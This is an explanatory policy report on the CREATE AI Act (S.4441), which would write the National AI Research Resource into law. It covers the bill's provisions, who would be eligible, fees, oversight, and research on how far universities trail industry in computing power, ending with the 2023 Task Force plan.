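# The CREATE AI Act (S.4441) and the National AI Research Resource

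## What the National AI Research Resource is and why it needs an act of Congress

On 29 April 2026 four US senators introduced the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), or CREATE AI Act. The bill, S.4441, would write the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) into federal law. The NAIRR is a shared service that connects US researchers, teachers and students to computing power, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot version in January 2024, and in September 2026 it paid for a center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. Congress has never passed a law requiring NSF to run the pilot or the center.

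S.4441 is a second attempt by the same four senators, Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker, who sponsored the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023, as MeriTalk noted. They gave somewhat different reasons for wanting the law in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), released by the Office of Senator Todd Young. Young talked about staying ahead of China, and Rounds about carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan. Heinrich talked about both wider access and safeguards against AI's harms. Booker said the cost of doing research had "pushed too many" of the country's AI researchers "to the sidelines".

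### What a user gets

Most users come for compute, the processing power needed to train, run or test an AI model. People usually measure it in chip-hours (one specialized AI chip working for one hour) or in the number of arithmetic operations. A graduate student who keeps eight chips busy for three days has used 576 chip-hours. A laptop can handle a small statistical model, but training a large language model or studying its internal workings in detail can take many such chips at once, and a department that owns none has to rent or borrow them.

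The NAIRR can supply that time on a university or government supercomputer, or as cloud credits, which are prepaid use of a commercial provider's machines. Users can also get datasets, software and access to pre-trained models. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists training and technical expertise alongside computing in its description of the new operations center. Even strong departments can need this help. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) describes a computational biology group at UC San Diego whose lab models had contributed to a major discovery about how the COVID-19 virus enters human cells. Its members still needed a video call with trainers to get set up before they could share their simulations through the National Data Platform, a sister project.

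The NAIRR itself owns very little of this. Under the Senate bill, it would "connect" people to resources that federal agencies, state governments and nongovernmental bodies provide. The operations center works the same way, with one web portal for reaching machines and data that other institutions own. The amount of compute available therefore depends on what those institutions contribute.

NSF is well suited to be a broker because it does no research of its own. Harris (2021), in *The National Science Foundation*, an overview for Congress, explains that the agency supports basic research and education in the non-medical sciences and engineering by paying outsiders to do the work. About 80 percent of its research and education money typically goes to colleges, universities and academic consortia. In fiscal year 2020, NSF gave out 74 percent of that money as grants, 21 percent through cooperative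 agreements, which involve the agency more closely than grants do, and 5 percent as contracts. It funds the NAIRR operations center through a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement with the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which works with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. NSF chooses, pays and oversees the NAIRR's operators, while university staff do the daily work.

### The definition in the 2020 Act

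The NAIRR entered federal law through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress enacted it as part of that year's defense policy bill, over President Trump's veto, on 1 January 2021. In Section 5106, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a Task Force of twelve experts to judge whether a national resource was feasible and advisable and to draw up a plan for one.

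Subsection (g) of that section holds the definition, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code. A National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is "a system that provides researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" with three things:

- access to compute resources;
- publicly available data sets, from government and elsewhere, that are ready for use with AI and "co-located" with the compute;
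- a research environment with suitable educational tools and user support.

The wording allows users from any scientific field, so it covers chemists who only apply AI as well as computer scientists who study it. It also sets no minimum amount of compute, so a service with a few dozen chips and a help desk could meet it.

"Co-located" fits present practice less well. It suggests that data is stored beside the machines that process it, which makes sense when a single lab's files may be too large to move conveniently. But the operations center plans to integrate scientific data stored in many places, and the National Data Platform leaves files on equipment that researchers choose and lets others access them over a network. The definition was written before anyone had built a NAIRR, and what NSF has built since is less centralized.

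The definition originally applied only within section 5106, where it described what the Task Force was to examine. S.4441 would apply the same definition to the permanent program by cross-reference. The House Science Committee (2026) did the same in its rewrite of the House's version of the bill. The name has varied more outside Congress. In November 2026 Hoke spelled out NAIRR as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", though the same university had used the statutory name in September.

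### Running a program that no statute names

Federal programs of this kind normally rest on two types of law. An authorization creates a program or gives an agency the power to run it, and an appropriation provides the money, usually a year at a time. Congress may authorize a program and then fund it at a lower level than it authorized, or not at all, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023). S.4441 is an authorization. It does not specify an amount of money and does not need to, because a law that gives an agency a costly function is enough authority for Congress to fund that function later.

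Congress can fund a program without authorizing it first. The Constitution requires only that money leave the Treasury under an appropriation made by law. The requirement to authorize first comes from the chambers' own rules, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. A House member can object to an unauthorized item in a spending bill, and if the chair agrees, the item is removed. But the House can waive the rule, and the Senate's version mostly restricts amendments that individual senators offer on the floor. Once an appropriation has become law, the agency can spend the money even if no authorization came before it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page quotes a 1998 Congressional Budget Office report on Treasury programs that received money without ever having had an explicit authorization of appropriations.

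NSF has a stronger legal basis than that. Its general powers, in title 42 of the U.S. Code, include supporting research and education through grants, contracts and "other arrangements", and fostering the development and use of computer methods for both. Congress also gave the agency the objective of strengthening research throughout the country and avoiding its "undue concentration". A program that gives computing time to university scientists fits easily under the computing clause, and one that reaches colleges with small budgets serves the second objective. An authorizing law need not be as detailed as the spending it supports, because the House, as Saturno notes, accepts a broad grant of authority if the activity falls within it.

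The pilot's survival is consistent with this reading. President Biden ordered NSF to launch it in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that an NSF spokesman had told the publication the pilot was continuing. An executive order cannot authorize appropriations unless it derives from a statute. Revoking Biden's order removed an instruction to NSF but did not change the agency's powers.

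The NAIRR can exist without an act of Congress, but without one, NSF can shrink or close it when priorities change, unless an appropriation directs otherwise. S.4441 would require the NSF director to establish the NAIRR within a year of enactment, and only another law could remove that requirement. The bill would do less to secure funding. If Congress didn't fund the NAIRR, NSF would still have its legal duty but might lack the money to carry it out, so the NAIRR could remain legally required but have few resources.

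### From introduction to signature

A bill becomes law when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills never get that far. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. It may also do nothing, in which case the bill dies without a vote. A bill that clears committee still needs floor time and a majority vote in the full chamber, and in the Senate it often needs 60 votes to end debate first. The other chamber then has to act.

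S.4441 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. The engineers' society ASME, in *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, expected the committee to take it up within weeks. In June, the American Institute of Physics' tracker listed five cosponsors, two Republicans and three Democrats, but no action after the introduction (AIP, 2026). In early September, PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act* page still showed the bill at the first stage. At the end of that month, News From The States, in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly act on before the November elections concerned household electricity costs.

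Sponsors often try to save time with a companion bill, a matching or similar proposal in the other chamber, so that both chambers can work at once. The companion to S.4441 is H.R.2385, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) introduced in March 2025. It has advanced further than the Senate bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) page lists it as passed by the full committee.

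In June 2026, the committee approved a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill while the bill keeps its number and its place in the process. Companion bills can end up with different texts this way. If each chamber passed its own version, one would have to accept the other's text, or the two would have to agree on a third, before the bill could go to the president.

They also have to do it before the current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end lapses. Every House seat is up for election every two years, so the House that meets in January is a new body, and unfinished bills do not carry over to it. Sponsors may reintroduce the same text, but the new bill gets a new number and starts from the first step, even if a committee approved the earlier one. The first CREATE AI Act lapsed with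 the 118th Congress after the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in 2024.

### Timeline

In December 2020 Congress passed the defense bill that contained the 2020 Act, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The Biden administration named the members of the Task Force in June 2021, as RTInsights reported in *National AI Research Resource Task Force Forms* (2021). In January 2023 the Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). House and Senate action on the first CREATE AI Act began in July 2023, Biden issued his executive order in October 2023, and the NSF pilot began in January 2024. In January 2025 the first bill lapsed and Trump revoked the order. House members introduced H.R.2385 in March 2025, and senators introduced S.4441 on 29 April 2026. The House Science Committee approved its rewritten bill on 25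 June 2026, and UC San Diego announced the operations center on 1 September. At the start of December 2026 the two bills had about a month left before they would lapse.

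## The Senate bill of April 2026, provision by provision

S.4441 would add a new title with four sections to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Section 5601 defines terms. Section 5602 creates the NAIRR and an office to oversee it, section 5603 lists what the NAIRR must offer, and section 5604 covers users, security, software, fees and outside advice. Most provisions are only a sentence or two long, so NSF would decide much of how the service works.

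### Sponsors and supporters

Todd Young of Indiana sponsored the bill, and Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker cosponsored it when he introduced it. Democrat Chuck Schumer of New York and Republican Jon Husted of Ohio joined a day later, on 30 April, according to PolicyRisk. The bill has three backers from each party and is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

In the joint release from Senator Todd Young's office, Young cited competition with China and argued that a NAIRR in statute would help the country's best researchers advance both innovation and safety. Heinrich wanted wider access, better-prepared workers and safeguards. Rounds expected universities in South Dakota to expand their existing AI work. Booker didn't want a few large companies alone to shape the future of AI research. Nearly all of the bill concerns access, so it does the most for Rounds's and Booker's goals.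 Apart from its research security rules, it has none of the safeguards Heinrich mentioned.

One university, Indiana, endorsed the bill. Its president, Pamela Whitten, said broader access for university and nonprofit researchers would speed up innovation. Three technology trade groups also endorsed it: the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet. Other supporters included Cognizant, an IT services company, and SeedAI, whose founder Austin Carson called access to compute, data and tools "major bottlenecks". The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was the only supporter to make a detailed case about AI safety. Some of the trade groups' members sell cloud computing and software, so they could become suppliers to the NAIRR.

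### What NSF would have to set up

The bill sets a one-year deadline to establish the NAIRR but no penalty for missing it, and it doesn't define what counts as "establishing" it. It also doesn't mention the pilot or the operations center. NSF could probably meet the deadline by designating its existing service as the NAIRR and putting the new office in charge, provided the service complied with the rest of the bill.

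The NAIRR would have two purposes. The first is to advance "artificial intelligence research and research that employs artificial intelligence". Like the 2020 definition, this wording covers people who only apply AI as well as those who study it. The second is to develop AI skills in the US workforce.

The bill doesn't define AI, so the definition in the 2020 Act would apply. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) defines AI as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. Both small forecasting models and frontier language models meet that definition. The bill doesn't reserve the NAIRR for projects that need a lot of compute, and a class of undergraduates learning to train small models would fit the second purpose well.

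The NAIRR would only connect people to other institutions' resources, so NSF wouldn't have to buy or build any machines. The clause that gives the NAIRR this role covers "United States researchers and educators". It omits students, but the list of eligible users and the 2020 definition of the NAIRR both include them, so the omission probably has no effect.

The new title would become part of the 2020 Act, which created the National AI Initiative, a government-wide effort that ends on 1 January 2031. The NAIRR would probably continue after that date, though the bill lacks a sentence to make this certain. The Act defines "Initiative" as the program set up under one particular section, and S.4441 would create the NAIRR under another.

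### The office in charge

The director would create a Program Management Office and appoint its head. The office would sit in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for supercomputers, networks and software that scientists share. It would draw up the NAIRR's budget, coordinate outside contributions and write the policies. It could also hand operational tasks to one or more nongovernmental organizations, which it would have to choose through "a competitive and transparent process".

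The office could run the NAIRR with its own staff, pick a single operator, or divide the work, for example by giving the web portal to one organization and training to another. The first version of the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) was stricter. It called for one operating entity, at least three full-time staff in the office, and a yearly review after which NSF would have to replace an operator that performed badly. S.4441 requires only "appropriate oversight", though the agreement between NSF and each operator would have to specify how often the office checks on the operator and what happens if the service is poor.

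NSF already has such an agreement, the five-year award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The bill does not settle whether that award could continue under the new office or NSF would have to hold another competition.

The White House would have a small role. The director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would share one decision with the NSF director, on whether to admit institutions that aren't on the bill's eligibility list.

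### Six kinds of resource

The office would have to provide computational resources, data, software, models, testbeds and educational resources. A testbed is a controlled setting for trying out an AI system. The 2020 Act uses the word this way when it allows federally funded AI institutes to build testbeds where users can evaluate systems before deploying them.

The bill doesn't specify how much of each resource the office must offer, or what type. The office could meet its duty to provide models by offering free copies of models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, or by offering credits for using a company's closed model over the internet. A scientist who wants to trace how a model arrives at an answer usually needs the weights, which companies with closed models seldom share.

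It would also need a process for accepting in-kind contributions, which are donations of resources such as cloud credits rather than cash. The bill has no rule on what donors may receive in return. By contrast, elsewhere in the 2020 Act, Congress allowed the Energy Department to take money from companies for AI research but banned "any special consideration" for a donor. If a cloud provider offered credits only for users of its newest chips, the office would have to rely on its own policies and general federal rules to decide whether to accept.

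The bill bars people who work for certain foreign governments from using the NAIRR, but it has no matching rule for donors. Other laws and NSF's own policies might still rule out a particular foreign supplier.

The office must publish a summary of the "categories" of resources available. The summary could list computing time without including how many chip-hours the NAIRR has or how long people wait for them.

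### Who could use it

Most users would have to meet two conditions. They must be a researcher, educator or student based in the United States, and they must have an affiliation with an eligible US-based institution. The bill lists these kinds:

- colleges and universities;
- nonprofit institutions;
- executive agencies, Congress, and agencies of the legislative and judicial branches;
- federally funded research and development centers, which are bodies such as national laboratories that contractors run for the government;
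- small businesses that have received federal funding;
- consortia made up of any of these.

The NSF and OSTP directors can jointly add other institutions. The table shows how these rules apply to seven people who live in the United States.

| Person | Could they apply? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student at a US university | Yes | Enrollment at an eligible university |
| Researcher at an AI safety nonprofit | Probably | Whether the nonprofit is exclusively scientific or educational |
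| Engineer at a small firm with a federal grant | Probably | Whether the engineer counts as a "researcher" |
| The same engineer at a firm that has never had federal funding | No | The two directors could admit the firm |
| Employee of a large AI company | No | The two directors could admit the company |
| Federal employee | Yes, in many cases | Being a researcher, educator or student, or having a "demonstrable mission-need" |
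| Person employed by the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia | No | No affiliation can override the exclusion |

Eligibility is simplest for doctoral students. It doesn't depend on their citizenship, field or grant funding, but it might depend on the type of college they attend. S.4441 defines a college more narrowly than the rest of the 2020 Act, which also covers certain vocational schools. Community colleges with two-year programs that count toward a bachelor's degree are eligible under either definition, but some schools with shorter job-training courses appear to be ineligible under the bill, even though its second purpose is workforce skills.

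Schoolteachers' eligibility is less clear. A private nonprofit school might qualify as an educational institution, but public schools belong to local government, and the eligibility list includes neither local nor state governments. A state agency could therefore lend its supercomputer to the NAIRR, but its own analysts would not be eligible to apply.

Whether the safety researcher qualifies depends on the bill's definition of a nonprofit institution, which comes from a 1980 technology law. Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines one as "owned and operated exclusively for scientific or educational purposes", with no earnings going to private shareholders or individuals. A group that only tests AI models and publishes the results should qualify. If the group also lobbied for AI legislation, NSF would have to decide how strictly to read "exclusively". The bill gives no guidance on this question,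 which could come up often because several AI safety organizations do both research and advocacy.

The engineer at the small firm can qualify through the firm's federal funding. The bill mentions two programs that fund research at small companies, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer, but funding from any executive agency counts. There is no minimum amount or time limit, so an award from 2015 would seem to count. "Funding" could also be read to include an ordinary contract to supply equipment to the government, though the examples point to research awards. The engineer must also be a "researcher", which the bill doesn't define. The term plausibly covers someone who designs experiments on new models, but not someone who maintains the company's website.

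The bill also sets aside a regulation under which the Small Business Administration counts a company's affiliates when measuring its size. This would help startups whose investors own large stakes in them and in other companies. A large AI company still couldn't easily qualify through a small subsidiary, because the Small Business Act itself requires a small business to be independently owned.

Without federal funding, the engineer's firm is ineligible. Joining a consortium with a university wouldn't help, because every member must itself be eligible. This rule is a problem for a new company that needs compute from the NAIRR to produce the results that would win its first grant.

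Large AI companies are not eligible to use the resource, although they can donate to it. But some of their staff also hold university posts, and because the bill doesn't define "affiliated", they could apparently apply through their universities. The office would need a policy on whether they could then use the results in their company work.

Federal employees can be eligible to use the resource in two ways. A scientist at the National Institutes of Health qualifies as a researcher at an executive agency, like researchers elsewhere on the bill's list. Federal employees who don't do research, such as auditors or congressional aides, can apply if they show a "demonstrable mission-need", as can staff at federally funded research centers. The bill doesn't specify what would demonstrate this need. The list includes both "Congress" and legislative branch agencies, but only agencies of the judicial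 branch, which may leave out judges and their clerks.

### The four excluded governments

The last person in the table falls under an exclusion for anyone who works for a listed foreign country or is authorized to act on its behalf. The list comes from a law that bans military purchases of certain magnets and metals. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists four countries, North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. PolicyRisk's *Acquisition of Sensitive Materials From Non-allied Foreign Nations*, a copy of the section updated in September 2026, lists the same four.

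The Justice Department's rules on sales of sensitive data cover a longer list of countries than the bill does, including Cuba and Venezuela (eCFR). S.4441 wouldn't exclude a visiting scholar who worked for either government.

The exclusion depends on employment and authorization, not citizenship, so a Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate in Texas could apply. The hard cases are people with some financial tie to a listed state. A professor at a Chinese public university who is visiting an American one for a year might count as "employed by a foreign country", depending on whether NSF treats the university as part of the state. A student on an Iranian government scholarship isn't an employee, but might have signed an agreement to work for the government later. NSF would also need to decide whether the exclusion covers employees of state-owned companies. The bill requires the NSF director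 to ensure that users meet the rule, but doesn't specify how to check.

Because S.4441 borrows its list of countries from the magnet ban, if Congress added a country to that ban for reasons of military supply, people working for that country's government would also lose access to the NAIRR. The bill would also cite the wrong subsection if Congress renumbered the magnet law again, and the error would remain until someone corrected it. In December 2024, Congress inserted two new subsections into that law, which moved the list from subsection (d) to subsection (f).

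Anyone who meets these requirements can apply for access but isn't guaranteed it. The office must create an application process, but the bill sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and doesn't require expert review. Congress did require a competitive process with peer review for the AI institutes in the 2020 Act. If requests for compute exceeded supply, the office could rank them by scientific merit, divide the time equally, favor colleges with few machines of their own, or hold a lottery.

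### Research security and open-source software

The office must make sure the NAIRR follows National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021. The memorandum directs agencies to require researchers who seek federal money to disclose foreign appointments and other outside support, and to require institutions that receive a lot of federal research money to have security programs. The bill also covers any policy that replaces the memorandum, so a future president could change the requirements without going to Congress.

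One member of the office would oversee this work. If the office delegated tasks to an operator, a member of the operator's leadership team would have to do the same for those tasks. For a university supercomputer center, this may require little more than a new title, since universities with large federal grants already have staff who handle these disclosures.

NSPM-33 is mainly about people and their obligations to foreign governments, not dangerous research. S.4441 doesn't restrict what users may build with the NAIRR's resources. For example, it has no provision on training a model to find weaknesses in computer networks. The office could cover such uses in its own policies.

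The bill would require the office to write policies that "encourage" people to release software as open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code. The policies would cover the programs that run the NAIRR and those that users develop with its help. Because the bill requires only encouragement, a small business could keep its code private. The office could also make exceptions for researchers who build tools for attacking AI systems to find their flaws, since they may have good reason not to publish those tools. The bill covers only "software", and it is unclear whether that includes the weights of a model a user has trained.

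### Fees and the free tier

The office may charge for access only under a fee schedule, which must include a free tier. Prices can differ by type of user and institution, and the office may charge some users enough to cover costs.

The bill sets no minimum size for the free tier. The office would set the size based on "available funds and anticipated costs and demand", so the free tier could be small in a year with little money. In principle, the office could offer each student ten free chip-hours and charge for the rest, as long as the NAIRR's main purpose was still to support research.

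Federal officials who collect money must normally deposit it in the Treasury, and their agency can't spend it unless Congress appropriates it. S.4441 would make an exception by letting the office keep the fees indefinitely and spend them on the NAIRR "without further appropriation". If a small business paid for computing time, for example, the office could put that money toward another user's project the same week.

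Fees are the only money the bill itself would make available. They are unlikely to raise much if most users are students and academics on the free tier. Higher fees would raise more but would put off some of the people Booker had in mind when he talked about the cost of research. The bill also leaves open how the office would divide the income with the institutions that own the machines.

### The advisory committee and the annual report

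The NSF director would appoint a committee to assess the whole Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, including the NAIRR. The bill takes the membership rules from an existing NSF committee on technology programs. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires that committee to have at least ten members, including at least three from the private sector and at least one with significant expertise in national security and economic competitiveness. Members can also come from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations and civil society. The rules don't require a specialist in AI safety.

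The existing committee operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires committees to announce their meetings and to open those meetings and their records to the public. S.4441 exempts the new committee from that law. The new committee could meet more quickly and with less paperwork, but outsiders would find it harder to learn what it had recommended, or whether members from industry had pushed for terms that suited their employers.

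Public scrutiny would then depend largely on the annual report that the director must publish on the NAIRR's "progress". The bill doesn't specify the report's contents. The original House bill, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), called for performance indicators, a yearly evaluation against them and periodic independent assessments. Under S.4441, NSF could publish the number of applications, the share it approved and the chip-hours it delivered, or only a few success stories.

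### No sum of money and no minimum of compute

S.4441 doesn't specify a sum for the NAIRR, although authorizing laws often do and several parts of the 2020 Act did. In that act, Congress authorized some $4.8 billion over five years for NSF's AI research and education, with the annual amount rising from $868 million in fiscal year 2021 to about $1.06 billion in 2025. It also authorized five years of funding for the Energy Department's AI research program, starting at $200 million, and $10 million for the first year of a new AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency. Those figures didn't guarantee any money, but they put on record what Congress thought each program should cost.

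Like the 2020 definition, the bill sets no minimum amount of compute. It doesn't specify a number of chips or chip-hours, and it doesn't require any agency or company to contribute a share of its machines.

### Safety in the press releases and in the bill

According to Young's release, the legislation would "also focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI for Americans". S.4441 doesn't contain those three nouns or the adjectives "safe", "reliable" or "trustworthy". It doesn't mention privacy or ethics either, and the only security it deals with is research security.

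A second release, the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, goes further and gives the NAIRR "four primary goals", including developing safe, reliable and trustworthy AI and testing, benchmarking and evaluating AI systems in use in the United States. It also promises a shared "AI data commons" and a testbed project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. None of this is in the bill, apart from the general words "data" and "testbeds". FedScoop repeated the data commons and the testbed project in its report on the bill.

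The promises come from the older bill. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Heinrich, Booker, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Expand Access* (2023), the release for the first CREATE AI Act, lists the same four goals and resources in almost identical words. The description was accurate then because the 2023 bill opened with those four purposes. The Senate Commerce Committee later replaced that text, and S.4441 has two different purposes. Heinrich's office seems to have reused the old description. Young's office updated the goals by dropping testing and evaluation and adding the workforce, as the new bill does, but kept the line about safe, reliable and trustworthy AI.

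A press release has no legal force, so NSF would have to follow the bill. The bill would allow safety research. Looking for deceptive behavior in a language model, or finding ways to make one refuse dangerous requests, is "artificial intelligence research" on any ordinary reading. A team testing a commercial chatbot for dangerous abilities could also apply, and might use a testbed. Research on AI policy is less clearly covered. A legal scholar who used a language model to compare court rulings would be doing "research that employs artificial intelligence", but one who wrote about liability for AI accidents without using AI might not fit either half of the first purpose.

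The 2020 Act already requires NSF's director to support research that contributes to "the development and deployment of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and S.4441 would leave that requirement in place. A policy of rejecting safety projects as a class would be hard to reconcile with it. But the requirement applies to NSF's AI research as a whole, so the agency could meet it with ordinary grants while giving safety projects very little of the NAIRR's compute.

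Under the 2023 wording, a safety researcher who was denied compute could have argued that the office had neglected the program's first purpose. S.4441 provides no basis for that argument. Safety projects would compete for compute with work in biology, climate science and every other field that uses AI, under criteria the office chose. The office could reserve a share of chip-hours for safety projects, but a later head of the office could legally end that reservation.

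## The 2023 plan and the shortage it was meant to fix

The case for the NAIRR starts from the claim that university researchers can't get the compute AI companies have. The evidence for this is very good at the top end of the field. The gap is smaller in everyday research, and some universities are much worse off than others.

### How far behind universities are

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) called the problem the "compute divide". The study covered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation in major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed concluded that access to compute was widening the gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities.

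*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic labs built about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81 percent in 2022. The paper drew on 650 notable models, meaning ones that were widely cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task, and counted as large those in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. The biggest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabeled data was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. It was trained on a national laboratory's supercomputers but used less than 1 percent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

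Most research isn't on that scale. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference. Groups with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic groups. This puts academics at a real disadvantage, but the gap is far smaller than a hundredfold.

The gap between academic researchers and the leading AI companies has since widened. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, identified none from academia. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months.

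*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source on how much computing power academics have. It reports an April 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for days at a time. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, 41 percent couldn't spread a job over several machines, and 66 percent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

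Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated what such equipment can do by timing single training steps and extrapolating to a full run. Pythia-1B is an open language model with a billion parameters, or weights. Its developers trained it on 64 chips in three days. On four A100s, data-center chips that many respondents had, training would take 41 days with standard settings or 18 days with careful tuning. Training a version with 6.9 billion parameters on the same four chips would take 170 days. So an academic group can train a small language model if it can wait several weeks, but a model several times larger is out of reach, even though it would still be far smaller than a commercial one.

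### Differences among universities

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers with more compute tended to have more citations, and compute also rose with national funding. But there was no strong correlation between compute and whether the researchers worked in academia or industry.

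That is hard to reconcile with a simple story of rich companies and poor universities. One reason may be that published papers leave out companies' secret training runs and projects that academics gave up on for lack of chips. Another is probably that universities differ so much.

NSF has offered free time on shared national machines for years. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top tier of US research universities, made up about 71 percent of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Even within that tier, they report, the median university in a state that wins little federal research money spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, compared with $14.9 million in other states. They also cite the latest annual survey of computing departments that grant doctorates, in which research spending at the 90th percentile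 rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

Teachers have a similar problem. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) quotes educators who have to "compete for resources" with researchers on campus machines, and describes departments that depend on a single technician because companies hire the others away. More free chips alone would mostly help people who already know how to apply for and use them, so a program for everyone else also needs training and support staff.

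### Stanford's national research cloud

The idea of a federal remedy came largely from Stanford University. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), were among the first to call for one, in late 2019, according to HAI's summary of *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) covered their proposal for a task force on a "National Research Cloud" and cited, as an example of the costs, the nearly $1.5 million of computing Google had needed to train one chatbot, Meena. HAI then brought together 22 universities and a group of lawmakers from both parties, and Congress ordered the Task Force in the 2020 Act.

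*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), Stanford's full blueprint, was published in October 2021, a few months after the Task Force began work. According to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021), its main argument was that companies favor work they can sell fairly soon, so if they also hold most of the compute, basic research whose benefits are decades away or not commercial at all will suffer. Russell Wald, who co-wrote the blueprint, gave GPS and the internet as examples of what long-term research had produced.

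The blueprint covered data as well as chips. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud*, Daniel Ho said that researchers outside industry had systematic trouble getting both. The 2020 definition of the NAIRR reflects the same concern, since it has data sets stored beside the compute.

### Who would have done what

Li was one of the Task Force's twelve members. Others included a vice president of Google Cloud, the head of the Texas Advanced Computing Center and a professor at UC San Diego, so both universities that now run the NAIRR operations center had a member on it. The Task Force's January 2023 report set four goals for the NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI.

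It proposed to divide the work among four kinds of body.

| Body | Who would be in it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Senior officials from agencies that fund AI research | Set strategy, approve the budget, choose suppliers |
| Program Management Office at NSF | 8 to 10 federal staff, some on loan from other agencies | Select, pay and oversee the operating entity |
| Operating entity | An independent organization outside government | Run the portal, help users, hand out computing time |
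| Resource providers | Universities, national laboratories, companies | Own and run the machines and data |

The Task Force copied this arrangement from the way federal agencies share large physics facilities, where one agency looks after the core and others pay for the experiments around it. It worried that an agency in sole charge would neglect scientists funded by other agencies. A majority of members wanted NSF as the home agency.

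The arrangement's split funding was a practical weakness. Congress would have given NSF the money for operations, but the much larger sum for machines and data would have gone to several agencies separately. If some of those agencies had received nothing in a given year, the NAIRR would have had user support but too few computers. S.4441 avoids some of this complexity by putting nearly everything under NSF.

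The computing power would have come from a mix of university clusters, government supercomputers and commercial cloud services, including at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. Users would have reached it through two zones, an open one for ordinary science and a secure one for sensitive data such as health records or confidential government statistics.

Larger requests would have faced more scrutiny. A teacher who wanted about $1,000 of computing, enough for one class for a semester, would have filled in a short form and had an answer within two weeks. Researchers with bigger projects would have applied to expert panels that met every quarter, or received computing time along with a grant from another agency. An ethics board would have helped write the rules for vetting projects, and every user would have taken yearly training in privacy and civil rights.

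The Task Force planned four phases. In the first year Congress would provide the money and NSF would choose an operating entity. The entity would then hire staff, build the portal and sign up suppliers. Researchers would get a basic service within 21 months of the launch, and the NAIRR would reach full size by the fourth year. The Task Force also suggested a quick pilot on existing machines so that researchers could start sooner.

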